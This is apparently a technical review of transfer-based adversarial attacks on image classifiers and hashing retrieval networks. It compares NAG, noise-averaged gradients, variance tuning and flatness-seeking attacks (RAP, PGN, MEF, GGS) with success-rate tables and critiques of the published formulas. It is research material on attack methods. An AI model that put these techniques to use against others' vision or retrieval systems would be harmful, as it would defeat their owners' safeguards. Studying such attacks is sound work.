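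An attacker can find vulnerable pairs of images and categories without access to the target model. In the supplementary examples, Xiao and Wang found that lotion was the most vulnerable category for a beer or soda advertisement, apparently because most lotion photographs contain bottles. A drink advertisement that featured a dog was closest to Welsh springer spaniels. Other matches seemed random, such as a phone with leopards and clogs, and attacks using those matches were less likely to succeed.

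For the main experiment, the researchers added a hashing layer to six ImageNet networks, following the HashNet method. Their retrieval accuracy ranged from 64.2% to 77.5% on 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers drew pairs from 500 source images and 100 target images, one per class, and discarded any pair already within the retrieval threshold. The perturbation budget was 32, twice the usual limit for transfer tests. They ran the three earlier attacks and the activation attack (AA), which makes the image's intermediate features resemble the target's.

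The table shows the average attack success rate over all pairs of different source and target networks. The last column comes from a separate experiment on ordinary classification.

| Attack | Retrieval, vulnerable pairs | Retrieval, normal pairs | Classification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 11.05 | 0.516 | 0.93 |
| AA | 9.22 | 0.22 | not tested |
| DI | 11.33 | 0.546 | 1.11 |
| DI-Mom | 11.61 | 0.87 | 4.19 |
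| NAG | 16.85 | 1.82 | 4.69 |

On vulnerable pairs, NAG transferred about 50% more often than PGD. It did better than PGD in 29 of the 30 combinations of networks and was the best of all the attacks in 26, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On normal pairs the relative gain was larger, but about half of NAG's total success came from one source network, ResNet152. Transfer from ResNet152 to ResNet101, which succeeded 14.4% of the time, alone accounted for a quarter of the total.

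The choice of image pair affected success far more than the choice of attack. PGD succeeded about 21 times as often on vulnerable pairs as on normal ones. If two images have similar codes on one network, they probably have fairly similar codes on another, so the attack has less distance to cover on both. Easy pairs alone could therefore produce a correlation between depth and transfer, just as easy images could. Comparing attacks on the same pairs controls for this when measuring NAG's average gain, but an analysis of the correlation across examples would have to adjust for the starting distance between the codes.

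Some of the success on vulnerable pairs may have little to do with the source's adversarial region. FGSM examples made on DenseNet161 succeeded on that network only 7.9% of the time, but on ResNet34 they succeeded 12.9% of the time. FGSM examples made on SeResNet50 also transferred slightly more often on average than PGD examples, although FGSM succeeded on SeResNet50 itself for 32.1% of the pairs and PGD for 99.5%. Some of these images may already have been close to retrieving the target class on the second network, so that almost any disturbance in roughly the right direction was enough. The results table has no row for unattacked images, which would have shown how much of the success this explains.

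### More tolerance without more transfer

The comparison between PGD and DI-Mom is the clearest evidence that noise tolerance does not predict transfer. At a budget of 32 and noise level 64, 70.2% of DI-Mom's examples remained adversarial on the source network, against 12.4% of PGD's. Yet at the same budget, the transfer rate on vulnerable pairs was 11.61% for DI-Mom and 11.05% for PGD. DI-Mom transferred better than PGD in 15 of the 30 combinations of networks.

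If volume mattered as the conjecture says, the gap in transfer between DI-Mom and PGD should have been enormous. More than half of DI-Mom's examples survived at noise level 64, while PGD's survival rate falls to half at about level 46, by interpolation. Even in 25 dimensions, the number Tramèr and colleagues counted on MNIST, a region of radius 64 has thousands of times the volume of one of radius 46.

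The near-tie could arise because the source's and target's boundaries are tilted relative to each other, so that DI-Mom pushes its examples deeper in directions that mostly affect the source network. The result on normal pairs supports noise tolerance more, since DI-Mom transferred 0.87% of the time and PGD 0.516%. But at such low rates, the averages depend largely on a few combinations of networks.

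NAG transferred better than both, but this doesn't show that a larger or deeper region is responsible, because adding noise while computing the gradient changes the perturbation itself. The noise may steer the attack away from details that matter only to the source model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that examples made by averaging gradients over Gaussian noise also survive rotation, blurring and image compression better. Tolerance to distortion could therefore be a side effect of averaging, with no influence of its own on transfer.

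One source network, DenseNet161, fits the idea badly. PGD examples made on it transferred to vulnerable pairs about 20% of the time, roughly twice the average for the other five sources. NAG raised this only to about 23%, and from DenseNet161 to ResNet152 it did much worse than PGD (19.4% against 30.0%). From DenseNet161 to ResNet34, NAG and DI were about equal (27.5% and 27.6%). The other five networks are ResNets or variants of them, and Xiao and Wang expected higher transfer within that family because its members' gradients are more alike. Twenty of the 30 combinations stay inside the family, so the average reflects transfer between closely related networks more than transfer between unrelated ones.

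### The weaker result on classifiers

In the supplementary material, Xiao and Wang adapted NAG to ordinary classifiers, eight of them this time. A classifier has no retrieval threshold, so they minimised

$$\mathbb E_{r}\Big[L_{CE}(x',y_t)+\lambda\,\big\|d(x'+r,\,x')\big\|_1\Big],$$

where $L_{CE}$ is small when the network confidently gives the target label $y_t$, and the second term measures how much noise changes the network's output. They set $\lambda$ to 50 and the noise level to 32. The attack succeeded if the target network gave the chosen label out of 100.

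With classifiers, NAG transferred 4.69% of the time and DI-Mom 4.19%, so NAG's clear lead in retrieval had almost disappeared. Both transferred more than four times as often as PGD, which managed 0.93%. DI-Mom's large advantage over PGD matches what its noise tolerance in retrieval would have predicted. But the noise was measured on retrieval networks, where DI-Mom had no such advantage, and those measurements can't simply be carried over to classifiers.

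DenseNet161 was again the exception, this time by a much wider margin. NAG examples made on it transferred to each of the seven other classifiers at most 1.0% of the time, while DI-Mom's averaged about 2.7%. NAG also succeeded on DenseNet161 itself only 90.7% of the time, whereas PGD always did. With Inception v3 as the source, NAG succeeded on the source 91.4% of the time and again transferred slightly less well than DI-Mom. On these two networks, requiring stability seems to have made the basic attack harder without improving transfer. NAG's average transfer rate would be about 5.3% without the DenseNet161 source, against 4.4% for DI-Mom.

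Xiao and Wang thought the gain was smaller on classifiers because they are more robust to random noise than hashing networks. NAG's objective converged much faster on classifiers, and the same noise level improved transfer less. They also noticed during training that the curvature of the loss varied more in the hashing networks, which suggested that a classifier's output is generally less sensitive to small changes in its input. If most targeted examples on a classifier already withstand the noise, requiring them to do so rules out few perturbations.

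This explanation is plausible, but the classification and retrieval versions differ in more than the type of network. The classification version uses a fixed penalty weight, while the retrieval version adjusts it. Under noise, the classification version is optimized to keep the output unchanged, and the retrieval version to keep it near the target. Xiao and Wang left the relation between noise and adversarial perturbations across different tasks for future research.

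### Attacks on hashing since 2021

Later research on hashing has mostly treated NAG as another attack and paid less attention to the measurement behind it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* as a targeted attack that works by improving transfer, but they compare their method with six other attacks that have full access to the network. Their tests therefore neither confirm nor contradict the link between noise tolerance and transfer.

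Newer attacks rely on other sources of transfer. In *Once and for All*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied how different hashing models group face images into clusters. They then trained a single perturbation, meant to work on any face, that moves images away from the overall centre of the codes. They reported gains in transfer of 10% to 70% over the best earlier methods. They explain transfer by the structure that models share in code space, which a test with noise around one image would not measure.

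Huang and Shen (2025), in *HUANG*, used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step their method nudges the image towards the target's code and pulls it back towards the original picture. Against a HashNet model with 16-bit codes on the NUS-WIDE photograph collection, the attack raised a score for how well results match the target label from 30.47 to 52.44. The best of five earlier attacks reached 43.82. These figures can't be compared with NAG's success rates, because NAG was not among the five and even unattacked images score 30.47. *DiffHash* (2025) also uses a diffusion model, guided by text, and claims better transfer than earlier targeted attacks.

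These methods add and remove noise while building an adversarial image, rather than testing how much noise the finished image can tolerate. The evidence that noise tolerance predicts transfer in retrieval still appears to come from the 2021 experiments.

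## Averaging gradients over Gaussian noise

NAG makes adversarial examples withstand noise by including noisy copies in the attack. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) had already used noisy copies to attack ordinary image classifiers, but for a different reason. They suspected that a source model's gradient contains a lot of fine detail that other models don't share, and that averaging the gradient over noisy copies would remove it.

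### Rough loss surfaces

Two accurate models both approximate the true boundaries between classes, so their losses should rise and fall in similar places on a large scale. But on a small scale, the gradient of a well-trained deep network can change sharply between neighbouring inputs. An attacker who follows the source model's gradient at a single point may be following a local variation in its loss that the target model doesn't share.

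A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the target's loss is simply $x$, while the source's is

$$J(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x).$$

The source's gradient, $1+5\cos(50x)$, ranges from −4 to 6. It is negative at 44% of points, and a gradient step from any of those points lowers the target's loss. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 leaves the constant 1 unchanged but multiplies the cosine term by $e^{-(50\times0.05)^2/2}$, or about 0.04. The averaged gradient lies between 0.78 and 1.22, so every step raises the target's loss.

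Wu and colleagues tested whether this happens in real networks by measuring the cosine between the source model's gradient and the target model's on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Averaging the source's gradient over noise raised the cosine, and adding more noisy copies raised it further. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, plotted the same comparison on a scale that ends at 0.2, so even the averaged gradient was nearly perpendicular to the target's. The cosine was still far above chance, since two random directions in 150,528 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.003. The target's gradient was not smoothed, so its own local fluctuations would also keep the cosine low.

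In their most direct test, Wu and Zhu compared two directions for changing a photograph of a table lamp. The first was ResNet-34's gradient averaged over 1,000 noisy copies of the photograph, and the second was the part of the ordinary gradient perpendicular to that average. A small step along either direction changed ResNet-34's label. A small step along the averaged gradient also changed DenseNet-121's label, but even a large step along the perpendicular part did not. Wu and Zhu reported consistent results for other models.

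### The attack and its transfer rates

The attack maximises the expected loss under noise within the usual budget:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J_\sigma(x'),\qquad J_\sigma(x')=\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[J(x'+\xi)\big].$$

The gradient of this expected loss is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies. Each step therefore draws $m$ copies and uses their mean gradient:

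$$G_t=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla J(x^t+\xi_i),\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G_t)\big).$$

This is the PGD step with $G_t$ in place of the ordinary gradient. With a single step of size $\epsilon$, it becomes FGSM with an averaged gradient.

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues averaged each gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. The noise had a standard deviation of 15 colour steps and the max-norm budget was also 15, so the noise was about as long as the largest perturbation allowed. They used only photographs that every model under test classified correctly, and counted an attack as successful if the target model gave any wrong label. Each iterated attack used 100 gradients per image, either in 100 ordinary steps or in five averaged steps.

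| Source and target | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | Iterated | Iterated, averaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 34.4 | 66.7 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-34 to DenseNet-121 | 46.3 | 71.1 | 51.5 | 76.4 |
| VGG-13 to ResNet-152 | 16.0 | 34.4 | 14.3 | 33.5 |
| VGG-19 to VGG-13 | 62.2 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Mean of all 20 pairs | 39.5 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 71.6 |

Averaging improved transfer for every pair, by a mean of about 25 percentage points. It also helped targeted attacks that used several source models at once. With ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 as joint sources and a budget of 20, averaging raised the share of examples that ResNet-152 gave the chosen label from 11.6% to 37.1%.

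The comparison with momentum is less fair, because the attacks with noise computed 20 times as many gradients as momentum alone over the same five steps. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18, momentum succeeded 72.7% of the time, noise averaging 84.5%, and the two together 91.1%.

Averaging did not help every source model. On CIFAR-10, it raised one-step transfer from ResNet-20 to a DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0%, but transfer to the same DenseNet from LeNet, a small network with a test accuracy of only 76.9%, stayed at about 29%. Wu and colleagues thought LeNet's decision boundaries were too different from those of the better models. If so, smoothing LeNet's gradient can't produce a direction that the other models share.

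### Larger regions or better directions

The gain from averaging has two possible explanations. One is that the attack selects examples that stay adversarial under noise. These lie in larger regions, which a second model is more likely to share. Wu and colleagues suggested this, arguing that an example robust to noise should also survive the differences between two models. The other explanation is that averaging removes gradient detail specific to the source model, and the cleaner direction works better on the target regardless of the region's size.

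The formula is consistent with both the region reading and the gradient reading, because maximising the expected loss under noise is the same procedure as following the averaged gradient. If the source model's loss were linear, averaging would change nothing and neither reading would predict a gain. For real networks, the readings differ about where the noise has to be. On the region reading, it has to be around the adversarial example, because that example's tolerance to noise is what matters, while on the gradient reading, noise around the clean image can be enough.

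One-step attacks can distinguish between these predictions. Averaged FGSM adds noise only to the clean image before taking its one step, so it never evaluates the resulting example under noise. Yet averaging improved FGSM by 25.5 points, slightly more than the 24.3 points it added to the iterated attack. Perturbation size can't explain this gain, because both versions of FGSM change every colour value by 15 levels, except where that would exceed the pixel range.

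Splitting the gradient also supports the gradient explanation. The part that averaging removes fools the source model but leaves the target unaffected. The gradient explanation predicts this, while the region explanation gives no particular reason to expect it.

Wu and colleagues also attacked fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary FGSM. Adversarial examples made on a network with no hidden layers (a linear classifier) fooled the deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time. Those made on a network with eight hidden layers fooled the others only 29% to 31% of the time. This fits the idea that rougher source models transfer worse, but the number of layers affects other things besides roughness, and Wu and colleagues did not measure roughness in this experiment.

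Their robustness test is harder to interpret. They made examples on DenseNet-121 to attack ResNet-34, then measured what share of the successful ones a distortion returned to the correct class. Examples made with averaged gradients withstood noise and the other distortions better than ordinary ones. If the rates refer to ResNet-34, as the description suggests, they measure how robust the examples were on the target, not on the source. Both readings are consistent with this result, because a better shared direction would also move an example further past the target's boundary.

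Transfer was highest with noise of about 15 colour steps for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. Both explanations could account for this peak, so it doesn't show which is right either. If noise helps by smoothing the gradient, too little would leave small fluctuations and too much would average over images that no longer resemble the original. The peak could also occur if noise helps by steering the attack into shared adversarial regions, since the attack may find no example within its perturbation limit that stays adversarial under very strong noise.

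The gradient explanation has better support overall, but these experiments don't rule out depth as the reason the examples transfer. A direction that keeps raising the loss over the whole step may also move the example further past the source model's decision boundary, and Wu and colleagues did not compare examples of equal depth.

### How smoothing limits changes in the gradient

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, proved a limit on how fast an averaged gradient can change. The simplest case is the loss $J(x)=|x|$, whose gradient jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. Averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient becomes

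$$J_\sigma'(x)=2\Phi(x/\sigma)-1.$$

Near zero, some noisy copies fall on each side of the jump and their gradients partly cancel. The average now rises gradually, and its steepest slope, at zero, is

$$\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\approx\frac{0.80}{\sigma}.$$

Doubling the noise halves the steepest slope.

The theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. Let $I$ be the largest length the source's gradient can have. With $\sigma=1$, the averaged gradient changes by at most $I\sqrt{2/\pi}$ per unit of distance. The proof rests on the fact that the rate of change of the averaged gradient along a unit direction $u$ can be written as

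$$\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla J(x+\sigma z)\,(u^\top z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d),$$

where $I_d$ is the identity matrix. The gradient's length never exceeds $I$, and $u^\top z$ is a standard Gaussian variable with a mean absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The length of the whole expression is therefore at most $I\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, however many dimensions there are.

For general $\sigma$, the paper's limit has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator where it should have $\sigma$. In the one-dimensional example with $\sigma=2$, the steepest slope is 0.40, which exceeds the printed limit of 0.20. The qualitative conclusion that more noise gives a smoother gradient still holds.

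The theorem concerns only the source model. It doesn't show that the smoothed gradient points in a direction that also fools the target model, so transfer needs separate evidence.

Yun and colleagues looked for that evidence by comparing many ways of changing an image before computing its gradient. They made adversarial examples on Inception v3 and measured how similar the gradients were from one attack step to the next. Attacks with more consistent gradients tended to transfer better. Gaussian noise combined with random resizing, scaling and translation gave the most consistent gradients. However, its examples transferred slightly less well than those made with a mixture of augmentations such as greyscale conversion, masking and sharpening, even though the noise attack used 165 altered copies of the image per step and the mixture used 30.

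Smoothness is therefore only part of the explanation, as Yun and colleagues acknowledged. The result also fits poorly with the shared-region explanation. If tolerance to Gaussian noise made examples transfer, the attack that optimised for it should have done at least as well as one built mostly from other changes.

Greyscale conversion is a simple alternative to noise. Resizing, scaling and translation alone gave an average transfer rate of 81.8% from Inception v3 to eleven other ImageNet models. Adding greyscale copies raised this to 87.0%. Adding variance tuning, which averages gradients over random noise, raised it to 88.8% but took about ten times as long.

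### Variance tuning

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, reached a similar method from a different starting point. They compared making an adversarial example to training a network, where noisy gradients can slow or mislead the search. They defined the gradient variance at $x$ as the average gradient nearby minus the gradient at $x$ itself:

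$$V(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla J(x+r_i)-\nabla J(x).$$

Despite its name, this is a difference between two vectors and has no squared term. At each step the attack adds the value from the previous position to the current gradient, so it follows

$$\nabla J(x_t)+V(x_{t-1}),$$

combined with momentum. If the image hardly moves between steps, the two single gradients nearly cancel and leave the neighbourhood average. Variance tuning is then close to the update of Wu and colleagues, with a delay of one step.

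The noise $r_i$ is uniform instead of Gaussian, but its spread is similar. Wang and He allowed each colour value to change by up to 24 steps in either direction, 1.5 times their budget of 16. Uniform noise in that range has a standard deviation of 13.9, close to the 15 that Wu and colleagues used. Both groups used 20 copies and found that more brought little further improvement.

With Inception v3 as the source and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, variance tuning raised the momentum attack's average success rate from 40.6% to 66.7% on three ordinary networks and from 10.7% to 27.2% on three adversarially trained ones. Both versions fooled the source on every photograph. The comparison again favours averaging, because the tuned attack computes about 20 times as many gradients.

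Wang and He's test of weaker noise also supports the gradient explanation. Transfer already improved markedly when each value could change by only 3.2 steps, a standard deviation of about 1.8. In Xiao and Wang's retrieval experiments, noise of about that strength barely reduced the survival of PGD examples. If classifiers behave similarly, few examples would fail a requirement to tolerate such faint noise, so a larger region probably doesn't explain the improvement. Faint noise can still smooth out ripples in the gradient if they are fine enough.

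Variance tuning adds much less against ordinary networks when the attack already transforms the image. With random resizing, translation and scaling, it raised the average success rate on the three ordinary networks from 80.7% to 86.1%, partly because there was less room for improvement. On the adversarially trained networks, the gain was still about 16 points, from 57.1% to 73.2%. Noise therefore provides some benefit that these transformations don't, at least against adversarially trained networks.

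### How noise averaging ranks now

The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues leaves out the attack of Wu and colleagues but includes variance tuning, which Wang helped to invent. Variance tuning ranked twelfth by average success among 27 attacks that change how the gradient is calculated. The averages used for this ranking exclude the source model, ResNet-50, but the benchmark's own averages include it.

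| Attack | Mean of 12 targets | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Momentum | 33.1 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 48.8 | 70.8 | 31.9 |
| PGN | 68.2 | 88.7 | 50.1 |
| MEF | 75.7 | 95.3 | 68.4 |
| OPS | 90.4 | 98.8 | 90.6 |

PGN and MEF, the two best attacks in that group, look for places where the loss is flat. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) argues that an averaged gradient can hide sharp spots, which a penalty on the largest nearby gradient would catch. OPS, the strongest attack in the table, belongs to a different group, attacks that transform the image, but it also uses noise, combining random perturbations with a range of transformations. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, so some of these differences may reflect extra computation.

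Variance tuning more than doubled momentum's success rate on ViT, but it still succeeded less than half as often there as on VGG-16. *Season* (2026) attributes such gaps to biases of the source model that neighbourhood averaging does not remove, such as a convolutional network's reliance on texture. In the one-dimensional example, noise that removes 96% of a fine ripple from the gradient removes only 3% of a ripple ten times as wide, so a broad bias could survive averaging almost intact. OPS reached 90.6% on ViT from the same convolutional source, which suggests that averaging over a wider variety of changes can overcome much of that bias.

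## Flat neighbourhoods and transfer

PGN and MEF search for adversarial examples in flat neighbourhoods, where the source model's loss changes little from one point to the next. Flatness differs from noise tolerance, which depends only on whether the wrong label remains when an example moves slightly. One adversarial example can therefore be in a flatter neighbourhood than another but tolerate less noise.

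### A steep, deep example and a flat, shallow one

Suppose a model has two classes, and the wrong class's score exceeds the correct one's by $m$. The loss is then $\log(1+e^m)$. Suppose also that $m$ grows at a constant rate with distance past a flat boundary. The table compares two examples under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Depth | Growth of $m$ per unit of distance | Loss | Slope of the loss | Noisy copies that return |
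|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steep but deep | 2 | 5 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.003% |
| Flat but shallow | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 42% |

The loss is about 50 times flatter around the shallow example than around the deep one, yet random noise returns the shallow example to its original class almost half the time. Noise hardly ever does this to the deep example, even though the loss around it varies a great deal.

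Flatness also depends on the scale of the model's scores. Doubling every score doesn't change any labels, so the adversarial region, noise tolerance and transfer rate stay the same, but the slope of the loss at the deep example doubles to 10. A flatness value therefore can't measure the size of a region, and comparing flatness values between two source models means little.

Flatness alone does not make an example adversarial. The loss is flat around a clean image that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, because the image and its neighbours all have a loss near zero. Attacks that search for flat regions must therefore also seek a high loss.

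### Three ways to ask for a flat neighbourhood

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), an attack from 2022, judges an example by the worst point near it. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, write its objective as

$$\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\;\min_{z\in B_\xi(x')}J(z,y),$$

where $B_\epsilon(x)$ contains the images within the budget and $B_\xi(x')$ is the neighbourhood of the adversarial example. In each round, an inner loop moves downhill from the current example to find a nearby point with a low loss. The attack then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to move the example uphill.

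RAP can only help where the loss curves. If the loss were linear, the lowest loss in the neighbourhood would always be the loss at the centre minus the same constant, so RAP and PGD would choose the same example.

RAP also increases depth. With 1,000 classes, a model must be wrong if it gives the correct class a probability below 1/1000, which is a loss above 6.9. If the lowest loss in the neighbourhood exceeds 6.9, the whole neighbourhood lies in the adversarial region, and the example's depth is at least the neighbourhood's radius. Better transfer from RAP would therefore not show whether flatness or depth was responsible.

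PGN penalises steepness directly. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* starts from the assumption that, of two adversarial examples for the same image, the one with the smaller maximum gradient nearby tends to transfer better. This leads to the objective

$$\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\Big[J(x',y)-\lambda\max_{z\in B_\zeta(x')}\|\nabla J(z,y)\|_2\Big].$$

Finding the steepest point in the neighbourhood is impractical, so PGN uses random points $z$ instead and applies both the loss and the penalty there. The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which PGN approximates from two ordinary gradients. Let $v$ be the direction of steepest descent at $z$, with length 1, and $\alpha$ a small step. Then

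$$\nabla J(z)-\lambda\nabla\|\nabla J(z)\|_2\;\approx\;(1-\delta)\,\nabla J(z)+\delta\,\nabla J(z+\alpha v),\qquad \delta=\lambda/\alpha.$$

With the usual setting of $\delta=0.5$, PGN averages the gradient at a random neighbour with the gradient at a point slightly downhill from it. It repeats this for 20 neighbours per step.

So PGN is another way of averaging gradients, and its success has the same two possible explanations as the success of noise averaging. Its neighbourhood is also very wide, since each colour value can change by up to 48 steps, three times the budget. A typical neighbour is therefore at least 1.7 times as far from the adversarial example as the clean image is.

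In a 2023 test, adding the gradient penalty to the plain iterated attack raised its average success rate on seven target models by 5.3 percentage points, and adding it to the momentum attack raised that attack's rate by 7.2 points. This is better evidence than a correlation because it comes from changing the objective and measuring the effect on transfer, but it doesn't separate the effect of flatness from the effect of depth.

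The attack by Qiu and colleagues, later renamed Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF), combines a high average loss with a low standard deviation:

$$E(J)-\lambda\,\sigma(J),$$

where both values come from random points around the example. In a small neighbourhood where each input value changes by at most $\xi$, the standard deviation is approximately $\|\nabla J\|_2\,\xi/\sqrt3$, so the objective is close to PGN's. The paper's proof has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values, because it replaces the square of a dot product with the product of two squared lengths. The connection to PGN still holds, but the printed formula makes the penalty look about 500 times stronger than it is for an image of 299 by 299 pixels.

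Qiu and colleagues found that random points soon have similar losses, so the penalty has little effect. They therefore move each point slightly towards lower loss before using it. To avoid computing extra gradients, they estimate the direction from gradients saved in the two previous steps.

The penalty itself may matter little. In the gradient of the objective, each point has a weight proportional to

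$$1-\lambda\,\frac{J_i-E(J)}{\sigma(J)}.$$

Qiu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the step size divided by the number of steps, about 0.0006 for their stated values. A point whose loss is two standard deviations below average then gets only 0.1% more weight than an average point. Yet they found that transfer peaked at this setting for most target models. Either their code uses a different scale, or nearly all of the gain in transfer comes from the averaging and the downhill moves rather than the weighting.

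Transfer improved as the points moved downhill, toward lower parts of the neighbourhood, by up to 15% of the budget, but it dropped sharply beyond 20%.

### The correlation between flatness and transfer

Qiu and colleagues tested the link between flatness and transfer in an appendix to the 2024 paper. They used nine attacks to make adversarial examples from 100 random images, first on ResNet-50 and then on Inception v3. They sampled 100 points around each example, within a radius of 0.5, and calculated two measures of flatness. One was the standard deviation of the loss at those points. The other was the loss slope, the average of

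$$\frac{|J(x_i)-J(x_0)|}{\|x_i-x_0\|_2},$$

where $x_0$ is the adversarial example and $x_i$ a sampled point. Low values mean a flat neighbourhood. They then measured the average transfer rate to other ImageNet networks.

The attacks were momentum (MI), five methods that refine it (NI, PI, VMI, VNI and EMI), and the three that look for flatness. VMI adds variance tuning to momentum. MEF was originally called NCS.

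| Attack | ResNet-50: standard deviation | Slope | Transfer (%) | Inception v3: standard deviation | Slope | Transfer (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MI | 0.4084 | 0.4403 | 58.25 | 0.9432 | 0.2989 | 48.50 |
| NI | 0.4077 | 0.3997 | 62.75 | 0.9392 | 0.2325 | 60.50 |
| PI | 0.4035 | 0.3354 | 68.63 | 0.9127 | 0.2144 | 66.00 |
| VMI | 0.4024 | 0.3488 | 79.25 | 0.9142 | 0.2289 | 71.50 |
| VNI | 0.3968 | 0.3176 | 83.85 | 0.9139 | 0.2001 | 77.50 |
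| EMI | 0.3946 | 0.3690 | 79.13 | 0.9118 | 0.2301 | 79.33 |
| RAP | 0.3939 | 0.0647 | 79.63 | 0.9112 | 0.0505 | 79.68 |
| PGN | 0.3940 | 0.1003 | 89.38 | 0.9101 | 0.0947 | 89.38 |
| NCS | 0.3937 | 0.0634 | 94.00 | 0.9072 | 0.0337 | 92.13 |

Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings and equals −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Qiu and colleagues reported coefficients between standard deviation and transfer of −0.92 on ResNet-50 and −1 on Inception v3, and coefficients between slope and transfer of −0.90 and −0.87, respectively. The values in the table give the same coefficients for slope, but −0.88 and −0.95 for standard deviation. All of these correlations are strong and suggest that attacks with flatter neighbourhoods transfer better.

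As in Xiao and Wang's retrieval experiments, each data point is an attack, not an individual example, so each correlation is computed from nine points. The nine attacks are also far from independent, because most build on momentum and three are designed to seek flatness. Without those three, the correlation between slope and transfer is still −0.83 on ResNet-50 but weakens to −0.60 on Inception v3.

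The flatter attacks also tend to need more computation. VMI, VNI and EMI each compute about 200 gradients per image, PGN 400 and RAP 2,500, many times more than plain momentum. The extra computation could explain some of the correlation. All the examples fooled the source model, but Qiu and colleagues did not compare their losses or how deep they lay, so depth could also explain part of the pattern.

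RAP fits the pattern worst. Its slope is lower than PGN's on both source models, but its transfer rate is also about 10 points lower. EMI's slope on ResNet-50 is more than five times RAP's, yet the two transfer almost equally well.

It is also unclear how far from each example the sampled points lie. If 0.5 is a Euclidean distance, it is less than 2% of the length of a perturbation that uses the full budget of 16/255. The slopes then imply that the loss typically changes by only 0.03 to 0.22, which is hard to reconcile with standard deviations of about 0.4 unless a few points have extreme values.

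If 0.5 is instead the largest change to each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise swamps the photograph. A typical point is then about 150 away from the adversarial example, and the slopes on ResNet-50 imply that the loss changes by about 66 for momentum and 9 for NCS. These changes would make sense if the loss fell to roughly the same level, with nearly the same spread, whatever the attack. The slope would then mostly measure how high the loss was at the adversarial example, and would give little information about the loss close to it.

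Attacks with similar slopes can transfer very differently to defended models. Qiu and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on three adversarially trained networks. NCS succeeded 57% of the time on average, VNI 31% and RAP 14%, although NCS and RAP had almost equal slopes.

They also tested the attacks on a model that uses randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over copies with added Gaussian noise. The flattest attacks, NCS and PGN, did worse than the others, although they should have done especially well if flatness helps by making examples withstand noise. With examples made on ResNet-50, EMI succeeded 69.9% of the time, RAP 66.6%, NCS 51.8% and PGN 50.3%. The order was similar with Inception v3. Ordinary mistakes by the smoothed model may account for part of every rate, but they can't easily explain why NCS and PGN did worse than EMI.

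### Flat but not high enough

Requiring flatness may leave an attack with a lower loss. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* that averaging gradients over random neighbours has this drawback, because the gradients point in partly different directions and their average raises the loss less efficiently.

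Their method, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), keeps the distance of each sample random but chooses its direction. It places sample $i$ at

$$\hat x_i=x'+|p|\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1}),$$

where $g_{i-1}$ is the gradient at the previous sample and $p$ is a list of random numbers, each up to twice the budget in size. The multiplication is separate for each colour value. All the samples therefore lie roughly uphill from the current example. After 20 samples, the attack adds up their gradients and takes a step with momentum.

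The trade-off is clearest in targeted attacks. The table shows success rates for examples made on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255. The target columns are averages over eight networks, excluding ResNet-50.

| Attack | Untargeted, source | Untargeted, targets | Targeted, source | Targeted, targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Momentum | 99.8 | 28.6 | 98.1 | 0.03 |
| Variance tuning | 99.8 | 48.1 | 96.6 | 0.5 |
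| RAP | 99.6 | 46.1 | 26.4 | 0.1 |
| PGN | 98.6 | 73.8 | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| GGS | 99.3 | 79.9 | 90.7 | 8.5 |

In the targeted test, PGN's examples failed to produce the chosen label on the source model about half the time, and RAP's about three quarters of the time. An example that fails on the source model has little chance of producing the chosen label on another model. GGS recovered most of the lost success on the source model, and its examples transferred more than five times as often as PGN's.

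Niu and colleagues also tested the effect of sampling alone. Random sampling gave an average untargeted transfer rate of 63.7%. Guiding the samples by the sum of all earlier gradients in the same step lowered the rate to 58.8%, while guiding them by only the latest gradient raised it to 79.9%. Success rates on the source model were similar, at 97.3%, 97.5% and 99.3% respectively. With the summed gradients, later samples all pointed in nearly the same direction and the attack explored too little.

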